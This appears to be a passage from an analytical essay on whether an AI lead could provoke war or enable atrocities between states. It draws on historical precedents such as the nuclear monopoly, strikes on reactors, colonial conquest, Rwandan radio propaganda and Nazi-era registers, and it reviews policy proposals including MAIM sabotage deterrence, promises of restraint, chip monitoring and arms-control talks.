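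Moral objections played a part, but the bomb was also less decisive than it seemed. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 atomic bombs. A military study the following year concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industry by 30 to 40 per cent without forcing a surrender, and the Soviet army might meanwhile have overrun western Europe. The American monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. It ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union, with the help of spies, tested its own bomb. The CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date.

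The US nuclear monopoly of the 1940s shows that a state can have a large lead without using it to attack or dominate its main rival. It is less reassuring about an AI that could disarm every opponent, because the bombs of the 1940s could not do that. Pruet and colleagues think the early Cold War may be the closest precedent for AI, but they stress its close calls and the role of luck.

### Strikes on nuclear programmes

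States have been more willing to attack the nuclear programmes of weaker rivals. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most happened during wars, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's raids on the Iranian power plant at Bushehr. Israel made two surprise attacks outside a war, neither of which started one. It destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007.

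Leaders have also planned many strikes they did not carry out. President Kennedy considered several options against China's nuclear programme, including tactical nuclear weapons. In 1969 the Soviet Union considered striking China. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks such an attack could well have led to war.

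*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) analysed cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack if they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. In 2020 other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of past violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but does not show that the interpretation is right.

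The expected consequences of an attack matter more in Fuhrmann's own case histories. Indian officials feared that the world would condemn them, and American officials thought the consequences of attacking China or North Korea would be too severe. Such concerns may matter most once leaders have a plan and must decide whether to carry it out.

Such an attack can lead to a much larger conflict, as it did in Iran. Fuhrmann had warned that Iran would be a harder target than Iraq or Syria, because an attacker would have to hit several sites instead of one. Israel attacked in June 2025, and American bombers joined in. The fighting lasted 12 days and killed about 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade, and afterwards international inspectors could not determine where it was. Eight months later, Israel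 and the United States went to war with Iran again.

These cases weaken one reason for doubting that anyone would bomb a data centre. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a war over activity that looks harmless, but Osirak was bombed even though it was officially a civilian reactor under international safeguards. The evidence is much more consistent with their other reason, that the rival has nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann describes only one attack on a nuclear-armed state's facilities, during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona plant and missed. This suggests that an AI programme would be in more danger in a country like Iran than in the United States or China.

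Destroying a building may also make its owner more determined. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the 1981 raid led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and much more serious weapons programme. An AI programme might recover faster than a nuclear one, because its owner can store copies of the software elsewhere.

### Conquest with a large technical lead

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so for them the nineteenth century may be a better guide than the Cold War. Pruet and colleagues cite the historian Daniel Headrick, whose *The Tools of Empire* (1981) explains how steamships and quinine extended Europe's military reach. In 1841 fever killed about a third of the Europeans on a British expedition up the Niger. In 1854 another crew took quinine daily, and none died. With quinine, Europeans could use steamships to carry soldiers and guns far inland.

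Machine guns made some colonial battles extremely unequal. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army killed about 11,000 people and lost 48 soldiers. According to Headrick, Europeans occupied or controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 per cent in 1914.

Mass killing often followed conquest. From 1904, German troops in what is now Namibia drove the Herero into the desert, cut them off from water and later put survivors in camps. Perhaps 65,000 of 80,000 Herero died, along with about half of the 20,000 Nama. In the Congo, King Leopold's agents took hostages and mutilated people to force villages to collect rubber. The population may have fallen by millions, though nobody had counted it beforehand.

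Little of this killing required advanced technology, since most of the deaths came from thirst, disease, hunger and forced labour. But better technology had given the conquerors control of people who could not strike back, and nobody at home made them stop. This supports the fear that a large lead in AI would make atrocities easier even if AI were never used to choose targets.

Technical gaps do not last if the weaker side can buy the same weapons. Ethiopia imported modern rifles and artillery and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Smaller states can now buy drones and download AI models, and international law no longer accepts conquest as it did then. These protections do much less for a minority persecuted by its own government, because the minority cannot import arms the way a state can.

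### Why adoption matters more than invention

Inventing a technology first may also give a country less of an advantage than it seems. Political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more from spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than from inventing it first or dominating one new industry. In the late nineteenth century, German firms led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy because its companies adopted machine tools widely and had enough engineers to use them. Japan later did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, where more of the economy made good use of computers.

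Factories took decades to adopt electricity. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories. They did not supply half until about 1920. Ding and Allan Dafoe argued in *Engines of Power* (2023) that electricity also changed armed forces slowly and across many activities.

This supports Fearon's expectation that AI would shift power slowly. But Ding's theory explains changes in economic power over decades, and it is based mainly on three industrial revolutions. A slow process can still produce a sudden military shock. Britain was the first country to use tanks in battle, in 1916, and in 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany. But Germany had learned to use them better, and France fell in six weeks. Adoption mattered more than invention, as Ding would expect,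 but France discovered Germany's advantage only when the fighting started. A slow shift also doesn't guarantee peace, since the Russian railways that worried Germany in 1914 were years from completion.

### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

In 1994 Rwanda's government organised the murder of at least 500,000 people, mostly from the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called for the extermination of the Tutsi. The genocide is the best case for testing how much mass communication adds to an atrocity, because researchers have estimated the effect numerically.

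Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills, which block radio signals, to estimate the effect of the broadcasts. Simply comparing places with and without the broadcasts would be misleading, since the station's founders may have put their transmitters where people were already hostile to Tutsis. He compared villages in the same district, adjusting for their altitude and distance from the transmitter, so that whether a hill stood in the way was close to random. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, and had usable data for 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages.

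Full RTLM coverage raised the number of participants by 62 to 69 per cent compared with no coverage (0.484 to 0.526 log points). Few villages had full coverage, so the national effect was smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 of the 509,000 prosecuted participants, or 10 per cent, to the station. They include 22,000 of the 77,000 militia members, and most of these 22,000 joined because people in neighbouring villages could hear the broadcasts. A station that did not call for genocide had no such effect, which suggests that the content of RTLM's broadcasts mattered, not just access to a radio.

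#### What the critics say

In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) objects that reception in a village is a poor measure of who listened. In the 1991 census, 34 per cent of households had radios, although by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure only about 20 per cent of people had reception. People may have carried radios to higher fields or listened with friends. One militia member listened on his roof each morning and told his neighbours the news. Danning also found that adding reception to the statistical model did not improve its predictions of participation in villages that were not used to fit it.

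Random errors in measuring who listened would normally make radio's effect look smaller than it was, so the first objection does not show that the estimate is too high. The failed prediction is stronger evidence against the estimate, though a real effect can be too small to improve a forecast much.

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus doubts that RTLM's broadcasts started most of the violence. Killing began at different times in different regions, and the pattern did not match the places the station probably reached. An international court listed about ten cases in which the station named people or places that killers then attacked. Even 200 such cases would be a tiny share of the total. Straus also cites a technician who testified that the station's transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than its 100-watt one in the capital. Yanagizawa-Drott's calculations, based on government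 data, put the mountain transmitter at 1,000 watts. If the technician was right, much of the estimated coverage is wrong.

Straus nevertheless concludes that radio had "a marginal but real impact", which is consistent with the 10 per cent figure. When he interviewed perpetrators, he found that local people had recruited most of them face to face. Propaganda therefore seems to have added to a genocide that the state and local leaders were already organising.

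AI could tailor propaganda to each reader, but a private message from a chatbot might not give people the same assurance as RTLM's broadcasts. Those broadcasts were public and had the government's backing, so listeners knew that their neighbours had heard them too and that nobody would punish the killers.

### Population registers under Nazi occupation

Records can help killers even if they were compiled for other purposes. The Dutch government had an unusually thorough population register before Germany invaded in 1940. A civil servant, J. L. Lentz, developed it further and designed an identity card system, according to Consider the Source NY. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register. Officials stamped their cards with a "J", and the authorities used the data to plan deportations, according to Lernen aus der Geschichte.

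The Anne Frank House gives these figures:

| Country | Jewish population | Killed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | about 104,000 | 74% |
| Belgium | about 66,000 | more than 25,000 | 38% |
| France | about 320,000 | about 80,000 | 25% |

If the Netherlands had lost the same share of its Jews as Belgium, about 53,000 people would have died instead of 104,000. But the records cannot account for the whole difference. In the Netherlands, Belgium and France, the Germans left everyday administration to local officials, as EHRI's *General Introduction Part II* explains, but the army ran occupied Belgium while Nazi civilians ran the Netherlands. Resistance also began earlier in Belgium and France, and France had more places to hide.

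Even a good list did not always let the authorities find the people on it. For the Paris round-up of July 1942, the police had cards for about 27,000 foreign and stateless Jews, but they arrested only about 13,000 people after warnings leaked and many hid. In March 1943, resistance members set fire to Amsterdam's registry and destroyed about 15 per cent of its cards, but by then the Germans had already deported many of the city's Jews.

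AI would weaken both forms of protection. It could search for people who had left their registered address. If no register existed, it could use people's purchases, friends or movements to guess who belonged to a group. Digital records also have copies, so burning down one building would not protect people.

### Weapons that states agreed not to use

States have sometimes refrained from using a dangerous weapon. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use. Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks in the Second World War but did not use them against one another on the battlefield. Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), attributes much of this restraint to a belief that gas was illegitimate. Fear of retaliation is a simpler explanation, and the cases where restraint failed are good evidence for it.

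Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, and neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate in kind. Nazi Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers but avoided using gas at the front. Iraq killed several thousand Kurds with gas at Halabja in 1988, and Syria's government attacked suburbs of Damascus with sarin in 2013. Restraint in using gas protected powerful enemies much better than civilians. An agreement that kept AI weapons out of war between great powers might also do little to prevent atrocities.

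The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how badly a treaty can fail when nobody can check compliance. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, in 1972 and soon afterwards secretly expanded its programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Western governments did not understand the scale of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

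An AI project would also be easy to disguise as civilian work. The larger difference is that generals lost little by giving up chemical and biological weapons, because gas could blow back on their own troops and diseases act slowly and spread unpredictably. AI is useful for almost everything armies do, so generals would find it much harder to give up.

### Whether war has declined

The history of war might show whether new technology has generally made war more or less common, but scholars disagree about the trend. Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), argued that nearly all kinds of violence have declined. By his figures, battle deaths fell from almost 300 a year per 100,000 people in the Second World War to fewer than one in the early twenty-first century. He credits trade, democracy, stronger states and changing attitudes. Uppsala University's count implies a rate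 of about 1.9 in 2025, which is higher than in the lowest years in Pinker's figures but still very low by twentieth-century standards.

Aaron Clauset tested whether this fall could be luck in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). He studied 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 and found that the death tolls of the larger ones roughly follow a power law. The chance that a war kills at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^−0.53, so wars that kill at least ten times as many are about 30 per cent as common. With a distribution like this, a few enormous wars cause most of the deaths, and long quiet periods occur by chance. Clauset calculated that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it was clear evidence of a change.

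If wars between great powers broke out at random, once every 50 years on average, the chance of none in 81 years would be e^(−81/50), or about 20 per cent. If they broke out every 25 years on average, the chance would be about 4 per cent. Whether 81 years without one is surprising therefore depends on how often one thinks such wars happened before.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller also found no general decline in war. He measured how often states used force against those they could realistically fight, and found that the rate rose during the Cold War and fell after it. Once a war began, it was as likely as ever to become very deadly. But Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2020) used a different statistical method and found signs that wars between states had become less deadly, most likely from about 1965.

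Pinker could still be right, because a real decline could go undetected for a century, but Clauset's result shows that the recent peace is a weak reason to think great-power war is nearly impossible. The period he studied covers most of industrialisation, the closest precedent for transformative AI, and the invention of machine guns, bombers and nuclear weapons. Clauset could not find a lasting change in how often wars broke out, which casts doubt on simple claims about technology's effect on war. Technologies may have made war both more and less likely, with the effects partly cancelling out. Industry also made it possible to fight wars as large as the two world wars, so technology can increase the harm from war even if wars don't become more frequent.

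### The trouble with famous cases

People remember crises that led to war, such as that of 1914, better than those that ended peacefully, which can make a danger look much larger than it was. In *Destined for War* (2017), Graham Allison examined 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and 12 of them (75 per cent) ended in war. That share depends on which cases he included. If he had missed 44 peaceful shifts in power, for example, the share would be 12 in 60, or 20 per cent.

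Fuhrmann and Kreps reduce this problem by including strikes that leaders considered but did not carry out. But governments keep many plans for such strikes classified, so the data cannot include them.

The record can also make a danger look too small. There has never been a thermonuclear war to study, and the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* traces much of the debate about nuclear weapons to the question of why. Deterrence may have worked, or people may have been lucky on occasions such as the false alarm of 1983. Rendall and colleagues think governments have become complacent because deterrence has not failed yet.

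Writers also choose the precedent that suits their argument. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares today's AI race with the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s, and concludes that the United States and China should agree on arms control. A writer who started with the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s might conclude that a leader can safely wait for its rival to catch up, and one who started with Omdurman might conclude that falling behind is fatal. Which comparison fits depends on whether AI can defeat nuclear deterrence and how fast it spreads, and history cannot settle either question.

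## What agreements and deterrence between states could do

Governments will have to choose policies before they know how fast AI will spread or whether it can defeat nuclear deterrence. Some writers want states to threaten one another's AI projects, while others want them to make credible promises, protect their own projects or agree on rules. A policy can remove one cause of war and add another, so it helps to ask whether each one addresses private information or the commitment problem, and what new fears it would create.

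### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It is supposed to work as follows:

1. A state considers a project to build superintelligence alone and dominate everyone else.
2. Its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the AI or lost it.
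3. They therefore threaten to disable the project.
4. The state expects its project to fail, so it holds back or lets its rivals watch what it is doing.

The sabotage could start mildly and escalate. Spies might read a developer's messages, and hackers or bribed employees might then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. Open cyber attacks on a data centre's cooling or power could follow, then missile strikes on the building, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

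Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default, because data centres are hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) deals with the commitment problem by preventing the shift in power. China would not have to trust an American promise about superintelligence if it could use sabotage to stop the United States from building one alone. But MAIM makes preventive attack a normal policy, and the sabotage could itself start a war.

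For MAIM to work, each side must know what would provoke an attack, the attack must succeed, and the fighting must stop there. Oscar Delaney of IAPS estimates about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would delay AI by at least six months. He multiplies three estimates: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60 per cent chance that it would then carry out effective attacks, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down.

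The same figures give a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. This would not necessarily lead to nuclear war, but a policy with a one in four chance of working and a one in six chance of causing an open confrontation is a serious gamble. The estimates are personal judgements, and the probabilities are not independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight.

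#### Whether anyone would know where the line was

Unlike a nuclear launch, AI progress is gradual, so the United States could keep adding chips and enlarging its training runs without ever taking a step that clearly justified an attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need earlier and clearer red lines than Hendrycks and colleagues had offered. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Delaney doubted that states could see enough of a rival's progress, or that sabotage would stop it for long.

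Delaney's later essay gives a partial answer. NATO does not say exactly what a Russian jet would have to do to be shot down, but the uncertainty still makes Russia more careful. China could also show where its limits are by starting with small cyber attacks, which would leave time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile.

A vague line is more dangerous if governments have to watch it for years. Suppose each of two governments has a 5 per cent chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other has crossed the line. The chance that at least one makes this mistake within ten years is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of this kind of misperception in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes their fear of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

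#### Whether sabotage would work and stay limited

Rehman and colleagues also argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably reply that stopping one project does not require destroying a whole industry. Delaney adds that China might only have to claim it had hidden malicious code in American models, because the US military might then be afraid to rely on them.

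But a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could use it to block later attacks. MAIM therefore gives a state determined to win a reason to hurry and to hide its work.

Hendrycks and colleagues favor sabotage by cyber attack partly because training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which would help to hide the cause. But if an attack looks like an ordinary fault, no one is warned to slow down, and an obvious attack gives the victim a reason to respond. Governments that expected sabotage might also blame a rival for faults that really were ordinary.

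Hendrycks and colleagues compare their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could escape retaliation. They want states to reach a similar understanding not to fortify their data centres. Mazarr objects that peace in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and hit back, whereas MAIM depends on each side's readiness to strike first.

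To make sabotage less deadly, states could build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, so that nobody bombs a site that is only running chatbots. Delaney points out that a supporter of MAIM should also want data centres to have less than the best possible cybersecurity, so that rivals can see inside and can hack them instead of bombing them. But weaker security would also make it easier for criminals and terrorists to steal the models, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent.

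### Promising not to dominate

A leading state could instead keep its advanced AI and promise not to use it to destroy other states' independence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make such a promise believable. If the United States succeeded, it would solve the commitment problem directly, and China would have no reason to attack.

The promise is hard to believe because, with overwhelming power, the United States would no longer need allies or trading partners and would lose little by breaking its word. Its intentions could also change. A sincere president might be followed by an ambitious one, or might become more ambitious once domination was possible.

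States often try to prove their sincerity by making sacrifices, but only some sacrifices help here. Suppose an aggressive government values dominating its rivals at 100 and spends 20 to look peaceful. That money is gone whether or not the government keeps its promise, so it would still gain 100 by breaking that promise. It would gladly spend the 20 to avoid being attacked while building its AI.

Suppose a government would gain 100 by breaking a promise. If it would also lose 20 by doing so, for example through damage to its reputation, it would still end up 80 ahead. The promise holds only if that loss is at least 100. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone would matter that much to a state that had outgrown the rest of the world.

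#### Laws, chips held abroad and weapons with locks

Some proposed measures would need no new technology. For example, Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. A 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. Similar wording could exclude an AI-run first strike, which might be over in a day and involve no soldiers.

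Developers could also train American AI systems to refuse to help violate other countries' sovereignty. But anyone with a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. Even a model that refuses might help build a successor that doesn't, or invent something harmless that someone else turns into a weapon.

More ambitiously, a state could place valuable property under someone else's control, so that it would risk losing the property if it broke the promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The host would have to act quickly, since a state powerful enough to conquer its rivals could probably take its chips back.

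Patell and Guest also consider weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, and systems that would automatically shut down important American assets, such as military data centres, if the United States struck first. The second idea resembles the 2015 UN resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, under which sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A false alarm could leave an innocent country defenceless, so its enemies would have a reason to cause one.

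They admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept such drastic limits today. Even modest measures could backfire. If the Pentagon announced new rules for secret weapons designed by AI, China might conclude that those weapons were nearly ready.

#### When a weak promise might be enough

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about promises if the rival is uncertain about what it faces. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give a state a decisive strategic advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 50 per cent chance that Washington would use it to destroy the Chinese state. Multiplied together, these give a 12.5 per cent chance of destruction. If American promises halved the chance that Washington would use its advantage this way, the chance of destruction would fall to about 6 per cent. The promises would prevent a war if China was willing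 to attack only when the chance of destruction was above 10 per cent.

If China were sure that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the same promises would reduce the danger only from 50 to 25 per cent, and China would still attack. Restraint is therefore most useful while leaders have doubts about superintelligence. It also has to last only until the rival catches up, which is much easier than keeping a permanent promise.

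Delaney is more sceptical that anything the United States did before gaining a decisive advantage could bind it afterwards. But he notes that a state with such an advantage might not want to use it. Overthrowing the Chinese government could be expensive, would sacrifice trade, and might lead to the destruction of American cities if any Chinese nuclear weapons survived.

### Protecting AI projects

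In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to prevent an attack on an AI project. Its owner can protect it, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the potential attacker.

Protecting AI systems costs money even if no attack comes, and an attacker can choose whatever the owner has left exposed. Threats of retaliation work best against attacks that are large and easy to trace. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI may not deter a state that is losing the race, since it might accept that damage in exchange for damaging a rival's more advanced AI. Reassuring foreign governments takes time because they pay more attention to what a state does than to what it says.

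These approaches can also conflict. A state cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them vulnerable to reassure its rivals. Forces that can retaliate can usually also strike first. Mueller therefore sees particular value in measures that make an attack less useful without threatening anyone, such as spare computing capacity and better ways to trace cyber attacks. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, although companies seeking investors have an incentive to do so.

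Mazarr combines several of these ideas in a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also gather better intelligence on its rivals' progress, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its whole society for cyber attacks, accidents and other harm from AI. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no state gets one clear chance to take over. He worries more about a series of smaller disasters, most of them not caused by great powers.

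Frelinger and Mueller set out a similar strategy called "AGI Rideout". The United States would make the AI industry more resilient, prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many options open as possible, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

Resilience makes a preventive attack less likely to succeed, but it doesn't reduce the motive for one. A Chinese government that believed an American superintelligence would end its rule might be more frightened by a well-protected project than by a vulnerable one. It might attack before the United States finished its defences. Mazarr's advice to keep investing could also encourage both countries to keep racing.

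These weaknesses matter less if power shifts slowly, as Mazarr expects. Resilience then has two large advantages over MAIM and restraint. A country can start building it without its rival's agreement, and many of the preparations would also help against terrorists.

### Making military AI easier to recognise

The usual way to limit a dangerous weapon is a treaty with inspections, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, and both are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. An inspector checking that a company was not developing military AI might need to see its code, its data and how it used them, which could reveal trade secrets and military weaknesses.

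Nuclear inspections are easier for states to accept than AI inspections would be, because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

One proposal is to make military uses of AI easier to recognise. This happened with rockets. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed their long-range missiles and their satellite launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them, while satellite launchers stayed above ground. Anyone looking from above could then tell them apart, though neither government had made the change for that purpose.

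Vaynman and Volpe want an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to create such differences deliberately. Members might require military AI to carry a digital watermark, run on special hardware and explain its decisions in a way people can check. Other countries would have to follow the rules to buy the technology, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group requires safeguards from countries that import nuclear equipment.

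Companies might take part in an agreement for commercial reasons. American chemical companies took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. AI companies might similarly fear losing government contracts.

A cartel could reduce private information about weapons that states were willing to declare. But although a watermark shows that a system is military, an unmarked system could be military too, because a state planning a surprise would leave the mark off.

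Vaynman and Volpe accept that states would cheat if cheating could bring a large or lasting advantage, or if the first state to reach AGI could eliminate its rivals. Their proposal therefore works best when the commitment problem is already mild. It might make ordinary competition over drones and missiles safer, but it offers little protection if AI could give one state a decisive advantage.

### What counting chips can and cannot show

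Monitoring AI chips avoids some of these difficulties, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. Hendrycks and colleagues propose requiring sellers to get a licence for each sale and owners to report every resale or move. Inspectors could visit data centres, and cameras that reveal tampering could confirm that the chips were still there. Satellites could find large undeclared sites.

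A chip could also help prove its location by replying to signals from known places. If a reply came back within one millisecond, the chip could be at most 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Network delays would make the estimate less exact, but Hendrycks and colleagues think it would usually be enough to identify the country.

Such checks would show roughly how much computing power a state had and where it was, but not what the chips were doing, or whether somebody had stolen a finished model or found a better way to train one.

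Inspectors could miss a large secret project if they failed to account for even a small share of a country's AI chips. Suppose a country has five million chips and a secret project needs 100,000. Inspectors who could account for 98 per cent of the chips might miss the whole project. If better methods each year halved the number of chips needed, the project would need only 12,500 after three years, and inspectors would have to account for more than 99.75 per cent.

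Patell and Guest explain that a rival would need proof that the AI systems it knew about were not dangerous and that no others existed. Counting chips helps only with the search for hidden systems. To check known systems, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an AI inspector that would examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project obeyed the rules. This could avoid exposing secrets, the main obstacle that Vaynman and Volpe identify. But the idea is still speculative, and both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector and know that nobody had retrained the model after it passed inspection.

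Better verification would help almost every other proposal. It would make false alarms less likely under MAIM and make promises of restraint easier to believe. Delaney recommends investing in it whether or not one supports MAIM.

### What governments have agreed so far

No treaty limits how capable an AI system a state may build, but the United States and China have agreed to talk. After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. In its statement, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

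This, like the two countries' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, is a political commitment and not a binding limit. An incident channel could reduce private information by letting one government explain an accident before the other treated it as an attack, but it would not stop either from gaining a dangerous lead.

#### Autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons have gone further, but progress has been slow. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. They did not decide whether the agreement would be binding.

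The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a new rule. Even if states adopt a protocol, it takes effect only six months after 20 of them have accepted it and binds only those that accept it. A protocol from the November conference therefore could not be in force before May 2027.

The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions without consensus, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia among the three opponents. But its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a binding treaty by 2026.

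A new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could reduce the risk of autonomous weapons starting a fight by mistake, if the major military powers joined. It would probably do less to prevent atrocities, because the convention covers wars, including civil wars for states that have accepted a 2001 amendment, but not riots and similar unrest. A government that used autonomous weapons against protesters might not violate it, although other laws would still forbid murder and persecution.

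#### Calls to slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter that asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months, but they did not. In October 2025 the institute organised a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

AI companies have since called for a slowdown themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Six technology companies signed an accord with him on internal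 controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and does not require them to slow down.

If the United States and China both slowed down, power would shift more gradually and they would have more time to negotiate. If only the leader slowed down, its rival would have less to fear, but the leader might start to worry about being overtaken.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail, because militaries want the abilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Delaney thinks an agreement might be possible if China were frightened enough to attack American AI projects, because it would then probably also be willing to limit its own projects. The two governments would still need a way to check on each other. American evaluators inside American companies might satisfy Washington, but Beijing would have little reason to believe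 their reports unless its own experts could verify them.
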